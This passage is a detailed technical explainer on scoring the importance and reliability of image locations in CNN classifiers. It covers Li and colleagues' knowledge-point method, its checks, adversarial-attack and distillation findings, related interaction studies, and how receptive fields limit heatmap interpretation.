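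Q_w(x₂ | x₁) ∝ exp[κ′ Σ_i w_i m_i]

where κ′ is another fixed concentration. The w_i are the importance weights of the locations in x₂. They can't be negative, and they add up to 1 within the image, so the exponent is κ′ times a weighted average of the match scores. The channel weights obey the same two rules, and each image has its own set of both.

To see how the fit determines importance, suppose we compare a photograph that has two locations, a cat's head and a wall, with one of another cat by a wall and one of a dog by a wall. For simplicity, the match scores are plain cosines.

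| Location | Best match in the other cat photograph | Best match in the dog photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Head | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Wall | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The two comparisons differ only at the head, so their weighted averages differ by 0.6w, where w is the head's weight. Suppose the network's outputs make the photograph nine times as probable given the other cat as given the dog. If we ignore the normalising sums, the fitted weight must satisfy exp(0.6 κ′ w) = 9. With κ′ = 5, this gives w = 0.73, which leaves 0.27 for the wall.

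With κ′ = 10, however, the answer is w = 0.37, and the wall gets the larger weight. The weights must add up to 1, so the wall gets whatever weight the head doesn't, even though it is no more useful than before. A real dataset has many more comparisons to constrain the weights, but their values still depend on κ′. Li and colleagues report using a concentration of 1,000 when they estimate importance, apparently for κ′. With equal weights on the 512 channels of VGG-16's last convolutional layer, this only multiplies an ordinary cosine by about 2.

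The fit alternates between two operations. Gradient descent first changes the location and channel weights to reduce the KL divergence between P and Q_w. The analyst then replaces every weight with its absolute value and divides each set by its sum. This second operation can increase a weight that the gradient step reduced. Suppose three location weights are 0.60, 0.39 and 0.01, and a gradient step changes them to 0.62, 0.41 and −0.03. Taking absolute values and rescaling gives 0.58, 0.39 and 0.03, so the smallest weight roughly triples. Small gradient steps keep this error small, and setting negative weights to zero instead of taking absolute values would avoid it.

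Multiplying by w_i in the exponent raises that location's likelihood to the power w_i. Li and colleagues compare this to *Robust Probabilistic Modeling with Bayesian Data Reweighting* (Wang, Kucukelbir and Blei, 2016), which raises the likelihood of each observation in a dataset to its own power. A power near zero flattens the likelihood, so the observation hardly affects the fit. But that paper uses low weights for a different purpose, to mark observations that conflict with the model's assumptions. For example, if parents watch a horror film on their child's account, a recommendation model can give that film a low weight because it doesn't fit the child's usual pattern. The weight doesn't measure how much the observation affects anything outside the model, and borrowing the formula doesn't give it that meaning.

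At VGG-16's last convolutional layer, each image also has many weights to fit, 196 for locations and 512 for channels. Li and colleagues supply features for 500 images with their code. In a set of that size, only 500 similarities depend directly on one image's 708 weights, so quite different weights might fit about equally well. Ruling out negative weights reduces the possibilities, but repeating the fit from different starting weights would be a sensible check.

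The weights always add up to 1, so they show how importance is distributed within an image, not how much there is in total. If all 196 locations matter equally, each gets about 0.005, whether the predicted class has a high or low probability. The match scores don't depend on the length of the original feature vectors, even though under average pooling and a linear head, a vector twice as long contributes twice as much to the logits (apart from the bias). The weights can reflect differences in length only indirectly, through the network's outputs.

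### Location arrows

The last stage projects the feature vector at each location to three numbers:

u_i = Λ h_i

Λ is a matrix with three rows and one column per channel. It is the same for all locations and all images at a given layer, and two losses determine it.

The similarity loss trains the arrows to reproduce P(x₂ | x₁), as the importance weights did. Each arrow in x₂ is again paired with its best match in x₁, and the weights w_i from the previous stage set how much each match counts. This time the match score is the von Mises–Fisher density of u_2i around the direction of u_1j, with a concentration that depends on the length of u_2i. Doubling h_i doubles u_i, so the length of a feature vector again affects the score.

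The similarity loss alone can't give the arrows a meaning in terms of classes. If every location arrow in every image turned together, all the angles between them and all the lengths would stay the same, and so would the loss. An arrow that points at "cat" could just as well point at "bus". The alignment loss fixes this by tying the location arrows to the arrow g of the whole image:

L_align = − average over images of Σ_i w_i cos(g, u_i)

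It is lowest when the important locations point the same way as their image. The total loss is

L = L_similarity + α L_align

and Li and colleagues set α to 0.1.

Li and colleagues derive the alignment loss from mutual information, which measures how much information the location arrows carry about the image arrow. One of its two parts increases as the location arrows get closer to g, and the other increases as the location arrows become more varied overall. They treat the second part as a constant, which leaves only the weighted cosine. The alignment loss therefore doesn't penalise a projection that makes all the arrows point in similar directions, so the similarity loss has to prevent that.

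The alignment loss also pulls reliability toward the network's prediction. If a network mistakes a land bird in front of a lake for a water bird, g points toward "water bird". The loss then gives important locations on the bird some reward for pointing that way too, even if their features favour the correct class. The effect is probably limited, because α is small and every location in the dataset shares the same Λ, so Λ can't move one location alone. For VGG-16's last convolutional layer, Λ has only 1,536 entries.

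The arrow's length measures importance less directly than the weight w_i does, and neither loss requires the two to match. A longer arrow has a higher concentration, so it distinguishes more sharply between good and bad matches, which is presumably why important locations tend to get longer arrows. Li and colleagues found that length and weight were strongly but not perfectly correlated.

The weight w_i and the arrow's length can also differ because the arrow depends only on the feature vector at its own location, while the weight can also depend on the rest of the image. For example, one visible ear may be essential for recognising a cat whose other ear is hidden, but dispensable when both ears are visible. If the ear's feature vector is the same in both photographs, its arrow is the same too, but its weight can differ.

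### Knowledge points

Once the arrows are in place, the class probabilities at a location follow from the same formula as for whole images:

p(c | u_i) = π_c exp[κ(‖u_i‖) cos(u_i, μ_c)] / Σ_j π_j exp[κ(‖u_i‖) cos(u_i, μ_j)]

where ‖u_i‖ is the arrow's length. Li and colleagues call a location a knowledge point if its highest class probability is above a threshold τ, which they set to 0.4. It is a reliable knowledge point if the class with that highest probability is the correct one. This last comparison is the only part of the scoring that needs the true label.

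Suppose there are three equally likely classes, and a location's arrow has cosines of 0.9 with cat, 0.2 with dog and −0.5 with car. The table shows the probabilities for arrows of three lengths pointing in this direction. The lengths are based on the same noise as in the earlier example of κ(l).

| Length | Concentration | Cat | Dog | Car | Knowledge point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13 | 0.2 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.29 | No |
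| 0.6 | 1 | 0.57 | 0.28 | 0.14 | Yes |
| 2.1 | 5 | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.001 | Yes |

For a concentration of 1, the calculation is exp(0.9) = 2.46, exp(0.2) = 1.22 and exp(−0.5) = 0.61. Dividing each by their sum, 4.29, gives the probabilities in the table. The arrows of length 0.6 and 2.1 are reliable knowledge points if the photograph shows a cat and unreliable ones if it shows a dog, in which case the longest arrow gives the wrong class the highest probability. The arrow of length 0.13 counts as neither, although it points in the same direction.

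The threshold therefore mixes the two scores. The count excludes a location with a short arrow even if it favours the correct class, so an analyst has to look at lengths and directions separately to find such locations.

The ratio of reliable knowledge points is the number of reliable points divided by the number of all knowledge points. It measures the quality of a layer's knowledge points but not their quantity. A layer with 40 knowledge points, 25 of them reliable, has a ratio of 62.5%. A layer with 10 knowledge points, 9 of them reliable, has a ratio of 90% but far fewer reliable points. Comparing layers or networks therefore requires both the ratio and the counts.

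The threshold of 0.4 is a compromise, as Li and colleagues explain, because a high threshold leaves few knowledge points and a low one lets in locations that barely distinguish between classes. A value of 0.4 is only slightly above chance with three classes, but four times chance with the ten classes in their experiments. A threshold below one half also admits near ties. A location with probabilities of 0.42 for cat and 0.41 for dog is a reliable knowledge point in a photograph of a cat and an unreliable one in a photograph of a dog, although it hardly favours either class. A finding about knowledge points is more convincing if it holds for several thresholds.

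The formula is closely related to the local logits. If κ(l) were equal to l, the exponent would be the dot product of u_i and μ_c, and the probabilities would be an ordinary softmax of a linear head that first reduces the features to three dimensions. The fitted arrows are mainly useful at earlier layers, where the network's own head can't produce local logits.

### The model's assumptions

The fitted similarity of two images adds up a separate contribution from each location, so it can't represent evidence that depends on a combination of locations. Suppose a network recognises a cat only if a photograph shows both ears and whiskers. We compare a photograph that has both with one that has only ears and one that has only whiskers, giving each feature a match score of 1 if it is there and 0 if it isn't. The network's outputs for the incomplete photographs are unlike its output for the full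 one, so both fitted similarities should be 0. But they equal the weight of the ears and the weight of the whiskers, which add up to 1, so they can't both be 0.

This is less of a problem in VGG-16 than in deeper networks, where Brendel and Bethge found stronger interactions between separate parts of an image. The matching also ignores how parts are arranged, because a location can match any other location. Brendel and Bethge tested whether arrangement matters by scrambling photographs to keep the local textures but lose the overall shapes. VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%. This supports the assumption for VGG-16, though they made the scrambled images to preserve statistics of the network's hidden features, which probably made the images easier for it to classify. The same scrambling technique doesn't work for ResNets, which Li and colleagues also analyse.

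The weights can't be negative, but they can still reflect evidence against a class. If two photographs both contain a dog lead, which counts against "wolf", the network's outputs for them will tend to be similar, so the lead's locations can get a positive weight. The weight can't show which way those locations push the output, so that has to come from the direction of the arrow.

The linear projection is a stronger assumption. A network applies many nonlinear steps after an early layer, and these can use information that no linear projection finds. Alain and Bengio's linear probes were nearly always wrong after the first block of ResNet-50, although everything the network later used to classify the images had to pass through that block. If an early layer has no knowledge points, then three linear combinations of its channels don't reveal the class, but the layer may well contain the information.

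Three dimensions also limit the number of classes. Li and colleagues picked ten at random from each dataset because more would clutter the picture. More classes would also affect the fit. Ten directions in three-dimensional space can all be about 66 degrees apart, but among 1,000 directions some pair must be within about 7 degrees of each other. Only very long arrows could separate neighbouring classes, and most classes would be next to some that the network doesn't confuse them with. An analyst could use more dimensions for the full ImageNet list but would lose the three-dimensional picture.

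Comparisons between layers need two further adjustments. Earlier layers have finer grids, so Li and colleagues shrink every feature map to the size of the last one. For VGG-16 this is 14 × 14. A feature map of 56 × 56 from the middle of the network then has one location for every 16 it had before. This gives every layer the same number of possible knowledge points, but it can blur or drop small details, which are what early layers mostly represent. (The ResNets in the study aren't quite standard either, since Li and colleagues changed the last block so that it no longer shrinks the grid.)

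They also rescale the arrows to the same average length in every layer so that they can use one threshold throughout. But length sets the concentration, so rescaling changes the class probabilities. If the arrows in some layer are on average a third as long as those in the last layer, rescaling triples their length. The arrow of length 0.13 in the table would then have a probability of just under 0.5 for cat and would become a knowledge point. After rescaling, the counts depend mostly on the arrows' directions and how unevenly their lengths are spread, and no longer show whether one layer's evidence is weaker overall.

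The importance weight w_i measures how well a location's matches in other images predict the similarity of the network's outputs. Its most important limitation is that it doesn't measure cause and effect, because the fit never involves altering a location and running the rest of the network. Suppose the cats in a dataset usually lie on sofas, no other animal does, and sofas have no effect on the network's output. Photographs with sofas would still tend to have similar outputs, so the sofa's locations could get high weights. The alignment loss would then favour arrows that point toward "cat", and the sofa could count as a set of reliable knowledge points, even though replacing its feature vectors with those from a copy of the photograph without the sofa would leave the output unchanged.

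## What have the paired scores shown, and how strong is the evidence?

The fit can give a high weight to a sofa that the network ignores, so the scores need checking. Li and colleagues ran three checks, then used the scores to study the effects of depth, training, attacks and distillation. Their findings are plausible and mostly agree with other work, but the checks are weaker than they look, and several of the findings lack a comparison needed to interpret them.

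### Networks and images

The experiments covered five combinations of network and dataset, with ten randomly selected classes from each dataset.

| Dataset | Networks | Classes |
|---|---|---|
| Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet | VGG-16, ResNet-34, MobileNet-V2 | Bridge, school bus, sports car, tabby cat, desk, golden retriever, frog, iPod, lifeboat, orange |
| COCO 2014, photographs of everyday scenes | ResNet-50 | Airplane, bed, bus, cat, couch, dining table, giraffe, person, pizza, train |
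| CUB-200-2011, photographs of birds | ResNet-34 | Ten species, including two albatrosses and two blackbirds |

Only ResNet-34 was used with two datasets, so a difference between the COCO and Tiny ImageNet results could come from the network or the images. The experiments on attacks and distillation used only VGG-16.

For COCO and the birds, Li and colleagues cropped every training and test image to the box around the labelled object. Cropping removes most of the background, where misleading evidence such as the lake behind a land bird would be, so these experiments can't show much about how well the reliability score exposes a misleading background. Some context survives the cropping. In the COCO results, the arrows for whole images of dining tables pointed in similar directions to those for pizzas, perhaps because a crop of a table often includes food.

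### Checks on the scores

The first check tests whether whole images with longer arrows have lower uncertainty, as they should if an arrow's length reflects how confidently the network classifies the image. Li and colleagues measured uncertainty as the entropy of the network's class probabilities, which is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when all classes are equally likely. The second check, at the last convolutional layer, compares the length of each location's arrow with its fitted importance weight. The table gives the correlations for both checks, and includes results for the projection method of Law and colleagues on the first check. The ± figures are standard deviations across images.

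| Dataset and network | Image arrow length and uncertainty | The same, with Law and colleagues' method | Location arrow length and importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny ImageNet, VGG-16 | −0.94 | −0.87 | 0.77 ± 0.16 |
| Tiny ImageNet, ResNet-34 | −0.94 | −0.89 | 0.82 ± 0.09 |
| Tiny ImageNet, MobileNet-V2 | −0.95 | −0.88 | 0.82 ± 0.13 |
| COCO, ResNet-50 | −0.84 | −0.77 | 0.76 ± 0.18 |
| CUB, ResNet-34 | −0.90 | −0.77 | 0.78 ± 0.17 |

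The correlations with uncertainty are very strong, but the fit almost guarantees them because it adjusts the arrows to reproduce the network's class probabilities, and a short arrow in this model can only represent an uncertain prediction. Li and colleagues also tried four general-purpose projections, including PCA and t-SNE, whose correlations ranged from −0.09 to −0.83. Those methods were at a disadvantage because they don't use the class probabilities. The method of Law and colleagues does use them, so it is a fairer comparison, and the new method's correlations were stronger by 0.05 to 0.13. This improvement is real but modest, and it applies to whole images rather than to locations within them.

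The correlations between length and importance are also high. Squaring them shows that the two quantities share about 57% to 68% of their variation, though the standard deviations show that the agreement is much weaker in some images. The check also isn't independent, because the importance weights determine how much each location counts when the method fits the arrows. If the weights were wrong about the sofa, the arrows could be wrong in the same way, and the correlation would still be high.

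The third check could in principle detect such an error, because it uses Shapley values computed from the network's actual output. Li and colleagues displayed these values next to the fitted weights for all five combinations. The maps look similar, which is some evidence that the weights track real effects. However, they compared the maps only visually, on selected images, and reported no correlation or error rate. The agreement can't be complete, because a location that opposes the class should have a negative Shapley value but can't have a negative weight.

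### Knowledge points in deeper layers and during training

In VGG-16 and ResNet-34 on Tiny ImageNet, the ratio of reliable knowledge points was higher in high layers than in low layers. The total number of knowledge points and the number of reliable ones both grew during training. In example images, knowledge points in high layers fell on the object more often than those in low layers. Li and colleagues conclude that networks build discriminative patterns in high layers from non-discriminative patterns in low layers.

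The trend with depth is credible because Alain and Bengio found the same trend using a different method, linear probes, whose error fell almost steadily from layer to layer. But both methods rely on linear projections, which can miss class information in early layers. The ratio is better evidence for this trend than the number of knowledge points, because rescaling the arrows in each layer changes how many locations pass the threshold.

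One of their illustrations may exaggerate the change. They picked locations that were reliable knowledge points in VGG-16's last convolutional layer and traced them back through earlier layers, where the features hardly favoured any class. Choosing locations by their final scores guarantees high scores in the last layer. Even if the scores in two layers were pure noise, the locations that scored best in one layer would tend to score worse in the other. A fairer illustration would follow all the locations, or choose them by where the object is.

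### What an adversarial attack changes

An adversarial attack makes a network misclassify an image by changing its pixels very slightly. Li and colleagues used projected gradient descent, which repeatedly moves each pixel value a little in the direction that increases the network's error. They took 20 steps of 0.1/255 and kept every value within 1/255 of the original, which is one brightness level in an ordinary image file. The attack was untargeted, meaning that any wrong class counted as a success.

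The attack changed the location arrows mainly in high layers, such as the last convolutional layer. One would expect this, since a successful attack has to change the output but starts from almost invisible changes to the pixels. The measure of changes in length is also imperfect. It averages the signed differences, so if one arrow grows by as much as another shrinks, the two changes cancel out.

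Li and colleagues also examined the locations that gave the wrong class a probability above 0.4 after the attack. Most of these locations had not strongly favoured the original class before the attack. Li and colleagues describe them as unimportant before the attack, but they plot the class probability at each location, not the fitted importance weight.

The finding also needs a comparison with the rest of the image. Suppose only 30 of 100 locations favoured the original class before the attack. Even if the attack struck at random, most of the locations it struck, about 70%, would not have favoured that class. The same plot for all locations would show whether the attack strikes such locations more often than a random attack would.

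Li and colleagues also traced the arrows step by step in the last convolutional layer and described four patterns. Their example is a dog that the network comes to classify as a cat.

| Type | Before the attack | During the attack | After the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Important for "dog" | Moves directly toward "cat" | Important for "cat" |
| 2 | Important for "dog" | Loses its dog features, then gains cat features | Important for "cat" |
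| 3 | Unimportant for "dog" | Gains cat features | Important for "cat" |
| 4 | Important for "dog" | Loses its dog features | Unimportant |

This is a good use of paired scores, because locations of types 1 and 2 could have the same importance at the start and end as a location that never changed, and an importance map alone wouldn't distinguish them. But the types describe example trajectories, and Li and colleagues don't report how common each one is. The types also leave out locations that are unimportant both before and after, such as a bare wall.

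### Distillation and the comparison with earlier work

Knowledge distillation trains one network, the student, to copy another, the teacher. Li and colleagues used a trained VGG-16 as the teacher and trained two more as students. One student learned to reproduce the teacher's last convolutional feature map, and the other the teacher's second-to-last fully connected layer. Li and colleagues then counted knowledge points in three convolutional layers of each network.

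The students generally had fewer reliable knowledge points than the teacher. The student that copied the fully connected layer had far fewer than the one that copied the convolutional layer. Its location arrows in the last convolutional layer also differed more from the teacher's in both direction and length. Li and colleagues infer that a student learns fewer reliable patterns in layers farther from the one it copies.

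That may well be right, but the evidence comes from only two students. Part of the result also follows from the design, because one student was trained to match the teacher at the same layer where the arrows were compared. More importantly, the experiment did not include a VGG-16 trained in the ordinary way on the same images. Without one, the experiment can't show whether distillation reduces the number of reliable knowledge points or whether any second network trained on these images would have fewer than this teacher.

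An earlier paper from the same group seems to say the opposite. Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining Knowledge Distillation by Quantifying the Knowledge*, conclude that distillation makes a network learn more visual concepts. Their concepts are regions of the input image about which the network keeps a lot of information. To find them, they divide the image into a 16 × 16 grid and add as much random noise to each cell as they can without much changing the features at a chosen layer. With σ_i as the amount of noise in cell i, the information lost there is

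H_i = log σ_i + ½ log(2πe)

A cell counts as a concept if its H_i is below the background average by more than a threshold, which was 0.2 for most networks. At that threshold, a concept cell tolerates at least 18% less noise than a typical background cell. The measure has no sign and does not involve classes. Cheng and colleagues treat concepts on the object as relevant to the task and those in the background as irrelevant, so they use position as a proxy for reliability.

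The baseline was a network with the same design as the student, trained directly on the labelled images. The table gives the average number of concepts on the object in VGG-16 for the bird dataset and for a set of land mammals from ImageNet.

| Images and layer | Teacher | Student | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, first fully connected layer | 34.0 | 29.6 | 22.5 |
| Birds, second | 34.6 | 32.9 | 23.3 |
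| Birds, third | 34.0 | 29.8 | 23.3 |
| Mammals, first | 36.8 | 36.0 | 36.5 |
| Mammals, second | 38.8 | 42.7 | 36.4 |

The two papers are compatible because they make different comparisons. Cheng and colleagues claim that the student has more concepts than the baseline, while Li and colleagues claim that it has fewer than the teacher. In four of the five rows here, the student also has fewer concepts than its teacher, which agrees with Li and colleagues' result. The papers agree on this pattern, but they count different things in different layers, so neither replicates the other. Cheng and colleagues attribute the exception in the last row to a higher average information loss in the teacher's background. Taken alone, a higher background loss would make it easier for the teacher's cells to count as concepts, so the explanation is incomplete at best.

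The advantage over the baseline may also depend heavily on the teacher's training data. In the main experiments, Cheng and colleagues used teachers that had first trained on ImageNet, while the baselines were trained from scratch. At VGG-16's first fully connected layer, a student of such a teacher had 43.8 concepts on the birds, 21.3 more than the baseline. The student in the table, whose teacher had not first trained on ImageNet, had only 7.1 more. Deeper networks gained less, and with ResNet-152 on the birds, the student had slightly fewer concepts on the object than the baseline at all three layers tested.

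Cheng and colleagues also report that students usually discard fewer concepts during training. At the same VGG-16 layer, the finished student retained 66% of all the concepts it had held at any point in training, compared with 50% for the baseline. This may be because a fixed teacher gives the student a steadier target than the labels do, although the pattern failed in some of the shallower networks.

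Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying the Knowledge in a DNN to Explain Knowledge Distillation for Classification*, extended the work to text and three-dimensional shapes. They renamed the concepts "knowledge points", a name Li and colleagues had already used for something else. In VGG-16 and VGG-19, the student still had more concepts on the object than the baseline when the grid size or the threshold changed. The same test would be useful for Li and colleagues' knowledge points.

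The extension also found a case where distillation left a network with fewer knowledge points than ordinary training did. The student copied only the teacher's final output, which had ten values. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues argue that such a small output carries little information about the teacher's features, and they limit their main claim to students that copy intermediate layers. This fits Li and colleagues' finding that the choice of copied layer matters. There is little other evidence, as the survey *Teacher-Student Architecture for Knowledge Distillation* (2023) notes that few studies analyse how much knowledge a teacher can pass on.

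### Replications and later work

Li and colleagues released their PyTorch implementation, so others can repeat the fit. Web searches for the paper's title turned up no independent replication, but these searches can miss papers that cite the work or use the method under another name. For now, the results are best treated as one group's findings.

That group's later work mostly concerns interactions, the joint effects of several parts of an input. This addresses the 2021 model's inability to represent evidence that depends on a combination of locations. Let v(T) be the output when only the parts in the set T are intact. The interaction of a set S is

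I(S) = Σ_{T⊆S} (−1)^{|S|−|T|} v(T)

For two parts and a baseline output of zero, this is the Harsanyi dividend that Hamilton and colleagues used. If the output is 0.5 with only a cat's ears, 0.5 with only its whiskers and 3 with both, the interaction of ears and whiskers is 3 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 2, so two thirds of the output depends on having both.

In *Layerwise Change of Knowledge in Neural Networks*, Cheng, Cheng and colleagues (2024) tracked interactions through the layers of several small networks. They trained a linear classifier on each layer's features and calculated the interactions behind the classifier's score for the true class. In most networks, the early and middle layers built up the interactions that the final output uses, along with many redundant ones that later layers removed. Later layers may therefore discard poor evidence as well as build up good evidence, which could explain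 why the ratio of reliable knowledge points rises with depth. This support isn't fully independent, because it again relies on linear classifiers.

The most recent study comes closer to scoring locations. Zhang, Ren and Lou (2026), in *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns*, divided an early feature map of VGG-16 and three ResNets into 5 × 5 blocks and took the ten blocks with the strongest average activation. They replaced the feature vectors in every possible combination of these blocks with a fixed baseline vector, which gives 1,024 versions of each image's feature map. For each version they recorded the log odds of the true class:

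v = log[p / (1 − p)]

where p is the probability of that class. A positive interaction therefore supports the correct class against all its rivals, and a negative one opposes it. The size of an interaction is a kind of importance and its sign a kind of reliability, but both now belong to a group of blocks. Unlike the fitted weights, they come from actual interventions.

Zhang, Ren and Lou also allow "OR" interactions, which take effect if at least one block in the group is intact. If either of two blocks is enough to raise the output from 0 to 1, the formula above needs three terms (1, 1 and −1) to describe this, while a single OR interaction of 1 is enough. Across image, language and shape models, an average of only 10 to 79 interactions per input had a noticeable effect, out of about 2,000 possible ones for the image networks. The 100 largest reproduced the outputs for all the masked versions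 almost perfectly (R² = 0.997).

The close match is only partly surprising, because a full set of interactions can reproduce any outputs exactly and the fit is designed to favor a solution with small total effects. The main finding is that so few interactions are enough. Zhang, Ren and Lou caution that interactions are not the only way to represent what a network does and are not fully equivalent to the function it computes. The method is also much coarser than scoring each location. A block in VGG-16 covers 22 × 22 locations, and the 15 unselected blocks always stay intact.

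They also trained two VGG-16 networks on separate halves of the Tiny ImageNet training set to test which interactions carry over to new data. The networks shared more than 70% of the total effect for single blocks, but only about a third for groups of six. Positive interactions carried over better than negative ones (42.7% versus 31.6%), so evidence for the correct class seems somewhat more consistent between networks than evidence against it.

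During training, interactions among many blocks first weakened and then grew again as the network began to overfit (learn details of the training images that don't help with new ones). Knowledge points counted on training images could keep increasing during overfitting, so a rising count, like the one Li and colleagues observed, doesn't always mean that the network is improving.

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Knowledge Distillation for Large Language Models* (Wang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) found that distilled student models rely on fewer strong interactions than the same models did before distillation. The strongest tenth of the students' interactions also usually overlapped more with the teacher's after distillation. In LLaMA-7B, the overlap rose from 21% to between 22% and 32%, depending on the distillation method, where chance would give 10%. Fewer strong interactions went with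 better performance in this study, whereas Cheng and colleagues took a larger number of concepts on the object as a sign of better learning. The two studies count different things, so neither count is a general measure of how much a network has learned.

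## Does a location in a deep layer still stand for one place in the image?

Heatmaps usually show the score of the top left cell in a 14 × 14 grid as a colour on the top left tile of the photograph. This is reasonable because a convolution keeps the layout of its input. Moving a cat 16 pixels to the right moves its responses in VGG-16's last feature map one cell to the right, apart from effects at the edges. But reading the colour as a score for the patch of image under the tile also assumes that the cell's feature vector describes that patch and not much else, and that the patch affects the output mainly through that cell. Both assumptions become less accurate in deeper layers.

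### How receptive fields grow

Two numbers per layer are enough to calculate a receptive field. R is its width in pixels, and J is the distance in pixels between the centres of neighbouring locations. Both start at 1. A layer with filters k cells wide, whose window moves s cells at a time (its stride), changes them to

R_new = R + (k − 1) · J

J_new = J · s

A 3 × 3 convolution with a stride of 1 therefore adds 2J pixels to the width of the receptive field and leaves J unchanged. VGG-16 has thirteen of these layers. Without pooling, J would stay at 1 and the last receptive field would be only 1 + 13 · 2 = 27 pixels wide. But each max-pooling step adds J pixels and then doubles J, so the convolutions after it each add twice as many pixels as those just before it.

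| Block of VGG-16 | 3 × 3 layers | Pixels between neighbouring locations | Pixels added by each layer | Receptive field after the block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 14 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 8 | 40 |
| 4 | 3 | 8 | 16 | 92 |
| 5 | 3 | 16 | 32 | 196 |

Deeper networks have much larger receptive fields. The *receptive field* code library, which accompanies *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Araujo, Norris and Sim, 2019), lists widths of 483 pixels for ResNet-50, 1,027 for ResNet-101 and 1,507 for ResNet-152. Yang and colleagues' lower figure of 443 for ResNet-50 probably reflects a different placement of the strides. The usual input is 224 pixels wide, so each of the 49 locations in ResNet-50's last feature map can in principle depend on every pixel of the photograph.

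### The pixels with real influence

These figures are the theoretical receptive field, the largest area that could affect a location at all. Most of that area has very little influence. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, explain this by the number of paths from a pixel to the location. Take a single row of pixels and three layers of filters, each three cells wide with equal weights. The receptive field is seven pixels wide, and the numbers of paths are

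1, 3, 6, 7, 6, 3, 1

On a two-dimensional grid, the numbers for the row and the column multiply, so the central pixel has 49 paths and a corner pixel has one. With more layers, this pattern approaches a bell curve. For n layers with filters k cells wide, its standard deviation is

√(n(k² − 1) / 12)

Going from 24 to 96 layers of 3 × 3 filters widens the theoretical field from 49 to 193 pixels but only doubles the standard deviation, from 4 to 8 pixels. The effective receptive field, the part with real influence, therefore takes up a shrinking share of the theoretical one as layers are added. *How deep convolutional neural networks lose spatial information with training* (2022) derives the same square-root growth by treating each layer as one step of diffusion, in which a pixel's influence spreads out.

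The derivation assumes equal or random weights, which trained networks don't have. Luo and colleagues therefore also measured the effective field in trained networks, using the gradient of a location's value with respect to each pixel. In a ResNet that labels the objects in street scenes, the theoretical field was 505 pixels wide. The effective field was about 100 pixels wide before training and almost 150 afterwards. Even after training, it covered less than a tenth of the theoretical field's area. Strides also enlarge the effective field, while skip connections, which carry a block's input past the block unchanged, make it smaller.

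A gradient only describes the effect of tiny changes. In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) covered parts of the image instead. For each channel, they picked the photographs that activated it most and made about 5,000 copies of each, with a random patch of 11 × 11 pixels over a different spot in every copy. They recorded how much each patch changed the activation, lined up the maps on the most active location and averaged them. The table gives their results for a network with AlexNet's design, trained on ImageNet.

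| Layer | Theoretical width in pixels | Measured width in pixels |
|---|---|---|
| First pooling layer | 19 | 17.9 |
| Second pooling layer | 67 | 36.7 |
| Third convolution | 99 | 51.1 |
| Fourth convolution | 131 | 60.4 |
| Last pooling layer | 195 | 70.3 |

*Context-Aware Single-Shot Detector* (2017) adapted this procedure to VGG-16 and found a width of about 104 pixels at the end of the network, compared with a theoretical width of 196. The narrower field helps location scores, but it still covers an area of about 42 tiles, since each tile in VGG-16's last feature map is 16 pixels wide. The tile therefore marks only the centre of a broad, blurred region. How much this matters depends on how strongly the surroundings affect the location's features, and Karjauv's test with covered backgrounds suggests that they have little effect at locations on an object.

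These fields are also averages. *Dead Pixel Test Using Effective Receptive Field* (2021) notes that it takes many images to measure the effective field cleanly. A bell curve centred on the tile could therefore fit the network on average but still be wrong for a particular location in a particular photograph.

### FAME traces single locations

Zhang and Günther (2026), in *FAME* (short for Feature Activation Map Explanation), examined individual locations. To find the pixels that drive one location of a 7 × 7 feature map, they alter the photograph until the feature vector there shrinks towards zero. The loss is the sum of the absolute values in that vector, and it ignores the other 48 locations. Each step changes the altered photograph x̄ by

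x̄ ← x̄ − η · g / max|g|

where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. The step size η is 1/255, so the most sensitive pixel moves by one brightness level per step and the others by less. After 500 steps, Zhang and Günther take the absolute difference between the altered photograph and the original, convert it to grey, blur it and scale it so that its highest value is 1. The bright areas are those that had to change most to empty the location.

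Zhang and Günther conclude that enlarging a feature map to the size of the image is unreliable in deep networks. In a photograph of a bear, some locations in ResNet-101's last feature map depended on a small part of the animal, such as the head or an ear, while others depended on much of the body and the background around it. Zhang and Günther also compared three face-recognition networks of different depths on a face in profile. In the shallowest, IResNet34, each location depended on a fairly fixed area of the image. In IResNet50 and IResNet101, the areas were larger and had also moved, so that locations in the top row of the feature map collected information from the centre of the face. A heatmap enlarged from such a feature map would colour the forehead or the hair when the evidence came from the nose.

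The shift is more worrying than the size of the fields, because a blurred tile would at least be in the right place. However, the evidence consists of example images, with no measure of how far or how often the fields move. The procedure may also exaggerate the fields' size, because Zhang and Günther used 500 steps even though they found that steps beyond about 300 mainly added background to the maps. The face networks also flatten the feature map and give each position its own weights, unlike most classifiers, such as ResNet-50, which averages all the positions. The later layers of the face networks can therefore use a corner of the grid for something other than the corner of the picture.

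In a second experiment, Zhang and Günther used the same procedure to lower the logit of the true class, which produces a map of pixels without any enlarging. They then removed the highest-ranked pixels from ImageNet photographs and measured how quickly the network's performance deteriorated, with higher scores indicating a better map. With 10% of the pixels removed, FAME scored 0.43 and Grad-CAM, which enlarges a 7 × 7 grid, scored 0.27. With 50% removed, FAME scored 2.17 and Grad-CAM scored 2.26. Enlarged maps therefore seem to miss many of the most important pixels but mark the broader region about as well. This would be expected if most locations in a classifier have wide fields that still lie roughly under their tiles.

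### Following a cue through the layers

Receptive fields describe what goes into a location. One can also start from a part of the image and ask which locations its effect on the output depends on. Wang and Lu did this with their matched runs on a photograph and on a copy without a particular cue.

For Waterbirds, the copy shows the same bird in the same position, but on a background of the other type. UrbanCars, a similar dataset, shows city cars and country cars with two misleading cues, the scene behind the car and an extra object next to it. Each cue matches the type of car in 95% of the training images. The copy has either a different scene or no extra object. Wang and Lu kept only the pairs in which removing the cue lowered the logit of the predicted class by at least 0.5, since a cue with no effect can't be followed.

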